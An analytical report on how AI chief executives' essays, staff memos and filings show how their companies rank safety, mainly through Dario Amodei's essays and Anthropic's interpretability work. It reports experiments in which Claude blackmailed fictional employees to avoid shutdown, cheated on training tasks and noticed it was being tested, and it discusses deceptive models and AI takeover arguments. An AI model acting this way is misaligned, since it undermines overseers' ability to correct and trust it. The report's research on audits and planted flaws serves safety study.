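# Chief executives' essays and memos as evidence of how AI companies rank safety

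## What these texts are and how to read them for priorities

Since 2024 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have published long essays and open letters about what more capable AI will bring, how fast companies should build it and what could go wrong. Some of what they write and say to their own staff also reaches the press. The companies rarely say what they would give up if making a system safe meant launching it later, earning less or letting fewer people use it, so employees, investors, legislators and researchers read these texts for clues. Here, a company's ranking of safety means what it gives up in such a conflict and what it refuses to give up.

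Most of the material comes from three chief executives. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. According to the biography on his site, he trained as a biophysicist and led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, now his main competitor. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He sometimes signs texts jointly with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, or its president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covers one that Altman and Brockman published in November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

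All three companies are frontier labs, meaning that they train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind is one too, but there is less to read by its head, Demis Hassabis. When the newsletter writer Michael Parekh surveyed fourteen voices on AI risk in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), he could draw on several essays by Amodei, but only on remarks and a call for a watchdog from Hassabis.

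Outsiders look to this writing because they can see little else. Labs decide in private when to start training a model, how much computing power their safety researchers get, and whether a worrying test result delays a launch. The public learned from an essay by Amodei in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported. The chief executives who write these texts also hold much of the power over such decisions. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the chief executives of all frontier labs "currently have extensive authority over model releases". If he is right, their views on safety matter more than a press officer's.

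These texts are also promotional. Amodei conceded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI companies praising AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists". Talking about dangers can serve a company as well, and Quartz read his January 2026 essay as a positioning statement as much as a threat assessment. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* similarly treats Altman's 2025 essay as a serious attempt both to inform and to persuade.

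Readers still draw inferences, sometimes from very little. One day after Amodei's November 2026 essay appeared, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, noticed that Amodei seldom mentioned international coordination, and concluded that he probably thinks a slowdown within the United States would be enough to make the risks very small. This is a reasonable guess based on what Amodei mostly left out, and Lifland added that Amodei never says it explicitly.

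In these texts, *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Amodei more often writes of *powerful AI*, a somewhat lower bar. He means a system that is more capable than top human experts in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that a "larval version" of it already existed. By September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared, Amodei (2026) thought it was starting to happen across the industry.

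*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, but Altman and Zuckerberg differ on whose aims should count. Altman wants systems that act on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". Zuckerberg, in the August 2026 letter on Meta's site, wants agents that share the goals of the individual using them, within legal and safety limits. Two companies can therefore both promise to work hard on alignment but mean different things by it.

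### Four kinds of text

How much weight a sentence deserves depends partly on who will read it and what happens to the author if it turns out wrong.

Executives have the most freedom when they write essays on their personal sites. Anyone may read such an essay, and a mistake damages the author's reputation, usually years later. Amodei could fill *Machines of Loving Grace* with bold predictions about medicine while saying that all of it "could very easily be wrong". These essays are not purely personal, though. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) mentions that Amodei gave reporters his 38-page essay of January 2026 before he published it. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet* summarizes Altman's argument, on his own blog, for massive investment in AI infrastructure, which is also his company's business case. Amodei also announced Anthropic's training delay on his own site,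 so these essays can contain company decisions as well as personal opinions.

A company stands behind a letter it publishes on its own site. Meta put Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter in its corporate newsroom in eight languages, according to PPC Land. Customers, regulators and shareholders read such letters, and his earlier one, of 30 July 2025, came out on the same day as Meta's second-quarter results. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) ties abundant AI to the company's mission and, in the same sentence, to the "economic engine" of its business. An error in such a text can embarrass the company and, if the company is listed, bring a lawsuit, because US securities law forbids materially misleading statements to investors. But judges tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording.

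Memos to staff have the best-informed readers. Employees can compare what the chief executive tells them with what they see at work, and a boss who misdescribes the company's priorities may lose their trust or drive them to leave. Outsiders, however, get these messages second-hand. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely. The Chinese business site Huxiu relayed the story in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), including his remark that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to agree. The reporters relied on two people who knew what happened at the meeting where he spoke. People who leak choose what to pass on, and executives know this. An executive who expects a leak is also addressing the press.

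The securities filing is the text with the heaviest penalty for error. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on a form called an S-1. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, according to Parekh's newsletter of the following Sunday, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Investors who buy the shares can sue if the filing misstates or omits a material fact, and they need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. This makes the facts in a filing unusually trustworthy, but it also gives the lawyers who draft the section on risks every reason to list each danger they can think of. A risk's presence on that list is therefore weak evidence of how much it worries management.

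### The main texts, October 2024 to November 2026

- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, personal site.
- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, personal site.
- April 2025: Amodei, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, personal site.
- 10 June 2025: Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, personal blog.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's site.
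- September 2025: Altman, *Abundant Intelligence*, personal blog.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, personal site.
- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's site.
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, personal site.
- 31 July 2026: *Building abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's site.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's site.
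- 6 September 2026: Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's site.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, personal site.
- October 2026: Altman, remarks to OpenAI staff, leaked to The Information.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic, S-1 registration statement.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, personal site.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman, post on limits to superintelligence, OpenAI's site.

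### Praising safety and ranking it

Almost every author on this list calls safety important, so the word alone cannot tell their companies apart. An invented case shows what could.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each plan to launch an AI agent that manages a customer's bank account. Both chief executives publish letters calling safety essential. Alder's chief executive adds that the agent will not launch until outside testers have tried for thirty days, and failed, to trick it into sending money to a stranger. He also promises refunds to customers who paid in advance if that takes past March. Birch's chief executive writes about safety at greater length and with more feeling, but names no product or date. In March, anyone can check whether Alder kept its word, but Birch's letter is too vague for anything the company does then to contradict it.

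Birch's chief executive has made a *costless statement*, a claim that a company could make just as easily if it were false. Alder's has made a *costly commitment*, a statement or act that gives up money, time or freedom, and so is harder for a company without the stated priority to copy. A costless statement can still be true, and Birch may care more about safety than Alder does, but readers can't tell from the letter. Alder may also be giving up less than it seems, and it has given up nothing if its engineers needed until summer anyway.

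Both sorts appear in Amodei's essay of November 2026. He writes in Part 2 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders cannot inspect that belief, so a company that never intended to stop could publish the same sentence. The training delay is different because it gives competitors time they can use. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic pushed back the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It is harder to say exactly how much Anthropic gave up, because only Anthropic knows what it would have done otherwise.

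Many real sentences fall somewhere in between. An executive may give up nothing by publishing a promise, but breaking it later can be damaging once employees and journalists can quote it back.

### Five questions for each text

Asking the same questions of every text makes the authors easier to compare. Parekh did something similar for fourteen authors, recording the main risk each one named, the remedy, the timeline and who they thought should decide. But his remedies column mixes what authors ask of governments and competitors with what their own companies will do, and the company's own conduct is what reveals a ranking. He also has no column for benefits. The five questions below cover both the company's conduct and the benefits.

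1. Which benefits does the author promise? The answer shows what the author would count as lost if a launch slipped. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade can put a price in lives on every month of delay. For someone who promises a personal agent to billions of people, restricted access is the loss to fear.

2. What speed does the author favour, and for whom? An executive can want the whole industry to slow down and his own company to keep up in the meantime. That seems to be roughly what Altman told his staff in October 2026, if the Huxiu account is accurate.

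3. Which risks does the author name, and where in the text? Altman gets to the "serious challenges" of superintelligence only near the end of his June 2025 essay. Position is weak evidence, since it may reflect habit or tact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential even when his subject is slowing it down.

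4. What does the company bind itself to? In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, and committed Anthropic alone to one of them: embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to the company. The limits on speed depend on other companies joining in, as Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, pointed out. She argued that a warning has to lead at some point to a decision about what a company will do differently.

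5. Who is to decide? By Parekh's count, twelve of the fourteen assume that a small group will, usually the labs, governments or some mixture of the two. For a ranking of safety, it helps to look for anyone who could overrule the author. Zuckerberg writes in the August 2026 letter that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He also notes that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so a good deal depends on how freely those directors can refuse him.

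## Amodei's essays on AI's benefits and dangers, 2024 to mid-2026

Between October 2024 and June 2026 Amodei published a long essay on what AI could do for people, another on how it could go wrong, and a third on what governments should do about it. His demands on governments grew a lot. In the first essay he proposed no safety rules for AI companies, and by the third he wanted governments to be able to keep a new model off the market. His view of authoritarian states hardly changed. In all three he insists that democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives, which limits how much of a slowdown he will consider.

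### The optimistic essay of October 2024

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by denying that he is a pessimist and explaining why he and Anthropic still talk mostly about risk. He thinks market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he writes, but people can still change how likely the dangers are, so his effort makes more difference there. He also worries about sounding like a propagandist, dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks a science-fiction tone makes readers take the subject less seriously.

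The point about market forces matters most for judging how a company ranks safety. A company that believes market forces will drive AI development whatever it does can move carefully, since someone will cure the diseases anyway, but it can also use that belief to excuse never stopping, since someone will build the dangerous systems too.

Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. That makes safety very valuable as a means to that future, but it leaves open what to do when a safety measure would delay a cure. A reader who agrees with him could argue for going slowly, because a catastrophe would forfeit all the benefits, or for going fast, because people are dying of cancer now. Amodei does not choose between these positions in this essay.

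Amodei defines powerful AI as a system with at least a Nobel Prize winner's ability in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as browsing, sending instructions or directing experiments. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought in 2024 that it might arrive as early as 2026.

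To consider how much such a country could speed up medicine, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps a science only until something else holds it back. He lists five possible limits: the pace of the physical world (cells grow at their own speed), the supply of data, the unpredictability of the system under study, what laws and people will permit, and the laws of physics.

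He then argues that a lack of intelligence holds biology back more than most biologists believe. He guesses that over half of its progress comes from a small number of tools and ideas, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that about one of these appears each year. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. He concludes that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

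Amodei does not predict a hundredfold speedup in biology, because animal experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He worries less about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. He points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months.

Amodei believes the decade after powerful AI could bring an end to nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would also grow by 20% a year. He says none of this rests on a rigorous method, but expecting such benefits gives him a strong motive both to build the technology and to make it safe.

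Amodei is much less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace, because it can help repressive governments with propaganda and surveillance just as it can help doctors. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting lead for military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it. The plan requires speed, but Amodei doesn't say what should happen if the coalition's own systems aren't safe when the time comes to scale them, and he doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

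### Five dangers and their remedies, January 2026

Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine being national security adviser to a major state. In his scenario, a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and can take ten actions for each one of ours. He listed five things the adviser should worry about.

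The first danger Amodei discusses is that AI systems themselves might act against people, which he calls "autonomy risks". He rejects the view that AI will only do as it is told, and cites experiments from his own company. In one, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left cheating possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways too, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would expose faults in the tasks. Testing before release is not certain to catch such behavior either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some tests that it was being tested.

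To address these risks, he wants companies to train models on a written "constitution" of values, so that good conduct comes more from a stable character than from a list of prohibitions. He wants them to use interpretability research, the subject of an essay he wrote in April 2025, to look inside models and find out how they produce their output. He also wants them to monitor their models in use and publish what goes wrong. But he doubts the worst companies will do any of this voluntarily while they compete for customers, and concludes that "the only solution is legislation".

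His second worry is that people will use obedient AI to kill on a large scale. He argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon usually have careers and settled lives, while the isolated people who want to kill strangers usually lack that skill. Patient tutoring from an AI could give it to them. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei wants laws to address this risk too, along with better defences such as air purification and faster vaccine development, though he expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology. He also supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

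Anthropic already pays to run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. For some models, these account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. This is one of the few figures Amodei gives in the three essays for what safety costs his company. The expense is substantial at Anthropic's size but hardly threatens the business. He admits that competitors could save the money by switching off their own classifiers, and nothing obliges Anthropic to keep paying for its own.

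The third danger Amodei describes is the use of AI to seize power, which worries him more than misuse by individuals. He fears swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that can read everyone's messages, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice better than any general's. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and finally AI companies, including his own.

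Amodei wants to bar the sale of chips, chip-making tools and datacentres to China, which he calls perhaps the most important single measure available. He would also supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence services for every purpose "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He does not rule out autonomous weapons, but asks for great caution and for oversight that stops a handful of people from commanding a drone army alone.

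His fourth class of danger is economic. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also fears fortunes so large that their owners control government policy. His remedies include better data on which jobs are disappearing, efforts to persuade business customers to do more with their existing staff, private giving, and higher taxes. All of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He describes these remedies as ways to buy time and doesn't claim that any of them solves the problem.

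The last class covers side effects of rapid progress, including radical changes to human biology, addiction to AI companions, people letting AI run their lives, and a loss of purpose. Amodei offers little beyond the hope that trustworthy AI will help people cope with these.

Anthropic was already doing most of what Amodei asks of companies in this essay, and most of his other proposals are for governments. The measure he presses hardest, a ban on chip sales to China, deprives chipmakers of a market and holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He may well be right about the ban, and some of his severest critics agree with him, but his support for it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

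### Why he would not stop, and why he wanted rules to wait

Near the end of the January essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that building powerful AI takes little more than data and computing power in the right combination, so if one company refuses to build it, another will do so almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by law or agreement, he thinks authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to persuade those states to stop, because the technology could bring so much money and military strength and nobody could enforce a deal.

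Amodei allows for one modest slowdown. If export controls keep advanced chips from China for a few years, the democracies gain a lead, and they can "spend" part of it on building their systems more carefully. With a three-year lead, for example, companies could devote one year to extra testing and still be two years ahead. They would have almost no time to spare if the lead were three months. He adds in a footnote that the controls can gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

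This passage contains the essay's plainest ranking of priorities. Democracies have to stay comfortably ahead of authoritarian states, and safety gets whatever time is left over. Amodei admits that building carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping that lead, but he has decided that safety gives way if the lead shrinks.

Amodei has reasons beyond national loyalty for putting the democracies' lead in AI first. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could replace them. Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves without AI of similar strength. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up, and he is not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter the leader. On this view, an authoritarian victory might be permanent. That would make it a disaster comparable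 to losing control of AI, and rushing to prevent it would count as a kind of safety measure. The weak point is the assumption that the democracies' own AI will obey them, because winning the race would gain them nothing if it didn't.

He was also cautious about regulation at home. He writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs voluntarily, but a law forces the same costs on companies that don't believe in the danger and may turn out to be right. Badly aimed rules waste effort and provoke a backlash that makes later rules harder to pass. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on what safeguards a model needs, and reports that lines which seemed important in advance often looked silly afterwards. So he wanted to begin with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act,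 which require large developers to disclose how they test their models. If the disclosures revealed a serious danger, legislators could write stronger rules aimed at it. Lawmakers were plainly among the intended readers, and in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, dated 26 January, Frazier (2026) assessed the policy advice as a possible guide for state and federal efforts.

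A company that has seen its own voluntary rules misfire knows something useful about drafting laws, but it can also cite that experience whenever it wants to loosen a promise that has become inconvenient.

Amodei also uses evidence unevenly. He distrusts predictions of disaster based on general arguments about incentives, because AI has so often surprised theorists. Yet his own claim that no deal with China could hold is an argument of that kind. He doesn't examine how inspectors might count chips or watch datacentres, or what a government might accept after a serious accident.

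### From disclosure to a power to block, June 2026

Less than five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how dangerous frontier AI could be to computer security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps loss of control not long after.

The trigger is slightly surprising, because in January Amodei had mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, on the grounds that they kill far fewer people than a plague would and that defenders had some hope of keeping up. A danger he had treated as secondary changed his policy, which somewhat supports his warning that rules written early tend to aim at the wrong thing. It also suggests that his list of dangers is a poor guide to which will come first.

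Amodei now wanted AI models to be regulated much as aircraft are by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies them before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Companies would also have to guard their model weights and report safety incidents promptly. To keep officials from abusing this power, he would confine it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

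The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). SB 53 uses a compute threshold ten times higher. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it called that threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

Not all companies wanted to go this far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, which does not let the evaluator stop a deployment. Anthropic's position on state AI laws was also unlikely to please the White House. President Trump had urged Congress to override those laws. Anthropic asked Congress to leave them in place unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami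 Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

Anthropic would fall under its own proposed rules and could lose months of sales if a model failed the tests, which is more than it risked by supporting disclosure. But its American competitors would face the same tests, so complying would not put it behind them, and an executive who mainly feared losing ground to less careful companies would want such a law. The proposal also places little burden on Anthropic until it becomes law. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) admits that it is more confident about some parts than others, which is honest and also leaves room to bargain.

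### What changed between the essays and what stayed

In June, Amodei still emphasizes AI's benefits, and he wants looser regulation of what AI will help invent even as he calls for stricter regulation of AI itself. He fears that a surge of good new medicines will overwhelm drug regulators, who typically take seven to eight years over each one. He asks them to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and to create faster routes to approval for treatments that work unusually well. He treats delay as harmful to patients, much as he did in 2024.

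Amodei's position on speed has changed less than his new proposal might suggest. A failed test would hold up one model, but the June essay sets no limit on how fast companies may develop the next. He also returns to the coalition of democracies, now writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He gives the coalition more safety duties than he did in 2024, and its members would coordinate their testing rules and renounce AI-powered repression. They would still share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.

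Anthropic's own commitments are still small compared with what it requests. Across the three essays, Amodei can point to the classifiers, the lengthy published safety reports, the founders' pledges, a promise to absorb rises in electricity prices and a plan to spend heavily in support of the June proposals. These take money and staff time, but none of them obliges Anthropic to delay training a model or to withhold one from release.

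Amodei's views changed most on who should control AI. In 2024 he wrote that it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally, but he named nobody who could overrule them. By June 2026 he thought that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to companies or governments, and he wanted checks on both. As a check on companies, he cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and said the industry should look for structures that go further.

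A commercial interest may have softened the wording in one place in the January essay. In the main text Amodei warns that undemocratic governments could seize large datacentres on their territory. In a footnote he adds that there are arguments for building them there if companies from democracies control them, because they could help democracies compete with China, though he still advises caution. AI companies badly need datacentres, and the argument for accepting a risk is again competition with China.

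### The objections

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz went through the January essay almost passage by passage. He thinks the world is on a path likely to kill everyone, but he called the essay good in many respects. He welcomed its stand on chips, although he disliked its hostile framing of China. He criticized Amodei for how he treats people more worried than himself and for proposing to do so little.

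The most serious objection is that Amodei misstates the pessimists' argument. He says they assume that an advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically complex and have picked up many humanlike motives from their training text. Mowshowitz calls this a clear strawman and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, whose example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky explains that he gave it one goal to keep the reasoning simple, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave in the same way. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any set of goals, so a capable enough system has a reason to acquire them.

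The critics are right about the number of goals, and Amodei's account would mislead a newcomer. His second point is harder to dismiss. He doubts that models choose their actions by working backwards from goals, since training can also teach them how to go about a task. A model might understand that seizing a datacentre would help it finish some software and still only write the software, because it was trained to work that way. Mowshowitz expects such habits to disappear as systems become more capable. Neither has evidence about systems that far beyond today's, so this part of the disagreement is unresolved.

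Amodei replies in the essay that he doesn't need the pessimists' argument to be alarmed. He argues that some models will behave strangely, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this is enough for "existential danger". He and his critics therefore agree that AI could destroy humanity, but disagree about how likely that is. Their disagreement matters in practice because a modest probability makes it easier to justify limited rules and continued building.

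Mowshowitz also objects to the label "autonomy risks", which he thinks lets readers avoid noticing that the subject is AI taking over and everyone dying. This seems only half fair, since Amodei writes several times in that part of the essay about AI exterminating humanity. But he uses the mild phrase in the heading and in the discussion of remedies, where a busy legislator is most likely to look. A stronger complaint is that Amodei analyses a "country of geniuses" as though its abilities would not grow. He says AI may be building its own successors within one or two years, and safeguards that suit the first generation may not hold for later ones.

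Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of a very dangerous situation might be sudden and hard to spot, so developers should assume they were in one until they had enough evidence that they weren't. In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments took much more significant action. The earlier statement is about developers' conduct and the later one is about laws. Amodei does apply a lower standard of proof to Anthropic's voluntary actions, but he was also telling governments to wait for the kind of warning that Anthropic had said might never come.

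The June essay is Amodei's best answer to Stewart's objection. He had promised to support strong rules if strong evidence appeared, and he did so within months of its appearing. That counts in his favour, since a company using uncertainty only as an excuse could have kept asking for more evidence. But the essay doesn't fully answer the objection. Mythos Preview was a warning that people could survive and learn from. There would be no such warning from a model that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, and waiting for evidence would be the wrong policy in that case.

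Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of racing. He reads the end of the January essay as a commitment to keep building regardless, with "a slight moderation" as the most Amodei can imagine, and notes that Amodei doesn't even propose preparing the means to slow down later. Amodei's defence is his argument about authoritarian states, which depends on his claim that they can't be brought to an agreement.

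Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, made a related objection to the June plan in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. He argued that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that controlling its deployment is not enough. The power Amodei describes applies when a company deploys a model, after the company has already trained it. A test at release would come too late if a system escaped control during development, or helped build a stronger one before any sale.

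Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might, "perhaps relatively soon", come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft. They would then require harsher measures, he wrote, but he did not want to call for those before the evidence justified them. He held that position for about three months, until he published the first of his essays calling on the industry to slow down.

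## Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability

In his essays on AI's benefits and dangers, Amodei gives few dates for anything Anthropic itself will do, so readers have little to check. But *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, sets Anthropic a research target for 2027, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to ask how close the company was to meeting it.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

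An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote, so a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote code for tipping. Developers don't write such instructions for a language model. They choose a general design, the training data and a training method, and the training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Amodei borrows a comparison from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who was among the first to study these numbers systematically and who likes to say that developers grow such systems more than they build them. A gardener similarly picks the species and puts up the trellis but doesn't decide where each leaf goes.

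Amodei traces several dangers to developers' ignorance of how their models work inside. They can't determine a model's aims from its numbers, so they mostly judge it by its behavior, and a deceitful model would behave well while they watched. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. The same ignorance had left the debate over deceptive AI unresolved, because in 2025 he saw no solid real-world evidence that models were scheming for power and no way to rule it out. It also makes misuse harder to prevent, because companies learn of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only when someone happens to find one that works.

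The urgency comes from Amodei's forecasts. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years, so in 2030 at the earliest, there will be a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that diagnoses faults in even very advanced models. By his estimates, the powerful systems could easily arrive before the scan. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

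### Features and circuits

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers, which it passes through a network of simple units called neurons. Researchers who looked inside image-recognition models in the 2010s found that some neurons responded to recognizable objects. One responded to cars, partly based on whether other neurons had detected wheels below. But Amodei recalls that most of the neurons Anthropic examined in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The researchers attributed this to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

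To separate the concepts mixed together in the model's activity, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent that activity as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Many features match a single recognizable idea. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

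A *circuit* is a group of features that work together on a step of the model's reasoning. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature sets off "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin". Tracing this circuit shows that the model worked out the state before answering. For safety, the hope is that researchers could trace a plan to deceive somebody in the same way. By April 2025 they had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects there are millions.

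### The search for a planted flaw

Finding features doesn't by itself make a model safer, as Amodei admits, so Anthropic tested its tools on a problem with a known answer. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to work out what it was. Amodei reports that more than one blue team succeeded, and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

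Planting a flaw is a sensible design, because researchers can score an investigation only if they already know what it should find. But the blue teams knew the model had a flaw, while people who audit a new model don't know whether it has one. Amodei's wording also suggests that some teams got little or nothing from interpretability, so the test is better evidence that skilled investigators can find a planted flaw than that they need interpretability to find it.

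A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal numbers into a paragraph of English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from that paragraph, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The paragraph therefore has to carry information about the numbers, but the training doesn't require it to explain them faithfully. The researchers then had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave.

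Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audits as a whole, which include much besides interpretability. In a test listed in a January 2026 entry on its *Alignment Science Blog*, the audits could catch models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it overtly. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

### The target, the requests and the ranking behind them

Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is sooner than he bets an MRI for AI will arrive, so he may have a less capable tool in mind, or he may be setting a goal he expects to be hard to reach.

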